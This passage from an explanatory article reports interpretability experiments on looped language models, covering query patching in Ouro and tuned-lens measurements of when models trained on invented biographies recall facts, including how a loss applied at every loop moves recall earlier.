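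Mu and Wang then looked at attention queries, which determine what information a token looks for. They copied the queries at the last position from loop 3 into the same layers of loop 1. Among questions that the model got right by loop 3, this corrected 90% of the smaller model's early mistakes and 97% of the larger model's. Queries from other questions corrected 24% and 21%, about what guessing would give. The later loop therefore seems to change what the model looks for, and the first loop can already find the answer once it has the right query.

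On natural questions, the larger model showed a weaker effect and the smaller model showed none. The main experiment also put the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether looping helps Ouro combine facts recalled from its weights.

### When does a looped model recall a fact?

Massoli and colleagues studied recall from the weights by training small models on invented biographies. Each model had an 11-layer block, which it ran four or eight times. The biographies covered 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people and gave each person's birth city, university, employer, major and birth date. To measure how much of a fact was readable after loop t, the researchers compared the prediction at that point with guessing:

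M(t) = log₂K − CE(t)

Here K is the number of possible values, and CE is the cross-entropy of the prediction in bits. With 200 possible cities, a perfect prediction scores 7.64 bits and a uniform guess scores zero. The researchers used both the model's own output step and a tuned lens, which first applies a linear map fitted to each depth. They fitted the lens on some of the people in the training data and tested it on others. For people the model had never seen, the lens did worse than uniform guessing, so it wasn't supplying the answers by itself.

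The facts became readable gradually, and this took more loops when the model had to store more facts. The table shows how many loops the tuned lens needed to reach 95% of its final score.

| People | Model with 4 loops | Model with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The final score, averaged over the five attributes, was 8.93 bits in all six cases, so the delay doesn't mean the models had learned the facts less well. With twice as many loops available, the models took almost twice as many to recall the same facts. The number of layers needed for the lookup can't explain this, because both models had the same block and the same data.

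From the first loop, the hidden states differed clearly from person to person, even for people the model had never seen. Differences between groups with different answers developed later, and only for people in the training data. This order resembles that in GPT-type models, which assemble a name before recalling facts.

Massoli and colleagues compared the looped models with ordinary ones, using a lower threshold of half the final score.

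| Model | Unrolled depth | Depth at half the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Looped | 44 or 88 layers | 23–65% |
| One pass through an 11-layer block | 11 layers | 65–92% |
| Ordinary, same width as the looped models | 44 or 88 layers | 81–88% |
| Ordinary, narrower, with about as many parameters as the looped models | 44 or 88 layers | 93–99% |

In the ordinary models, most of the information became readable only near the end. This need not contradict the evidence for early recall, because the measurements concern different positions. The lens was applied at the position where the model predicts the attribute, which corresponds to the last position in a factual prompt. In GPT-2 XL, attention also extracted most answers there in the second half of the layers, after earlier MLP sublayers had processed the subject. A linear lens can miss information in another form, so the 81% to 88% range shows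 when the answer becomes easy to read, not when the model first uses the stored fact.

### Rewarding an answer at every loop

In these experiments, the training loss depended only on the prediction after the last loop. Recalling a fact in loop 1 brought no direct benefit over recalling it in loop 8, as long as the answer was ready in time. Massoli and colleagues tested whether this caused the delay by training eight more models with the average loss over all T loops:

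loss = (1/T) Σₜ CE(t)

Each model trained with the new loss had a counterpart with the same block, data and number of loops but a loss only at the end. All eight models with the new loss reached 8.89 to 8.90 bits after the first loop, within 0.02 bits of their final score. The counterparts needed between 2.0 and 6.8 loops to reach 95% of their final score on the tuned lens. Both kinds of model ended with nearly the same score.

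The hidden states themselves must have changed in the new models, because the tuned lens, fitted in the same way for both kinds of model, recovered 8.92 to 8.93 bits after the first loop in the new models and at most 5.3 in the others. This check was needed because the new models also had a separate normalisation step for reading each loop, which could have made early answers easier to decode without changing when the model recalled them. There was only one run per configuration, but the difference was large in all eight.

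So the depth at which these models recall a fact depends on what training rewards as well as on the architecture. Most ordinary language models also train on the prediction after the last layer, so training doesn't directly reward making an answer readable early. It may do so indirectly, since a fact that is available early can help with later steps such as a second hop. The experiment can't show whether the same change would move recall into the shallow third of an ordinary model, because the first loop already includes every layer of the block.
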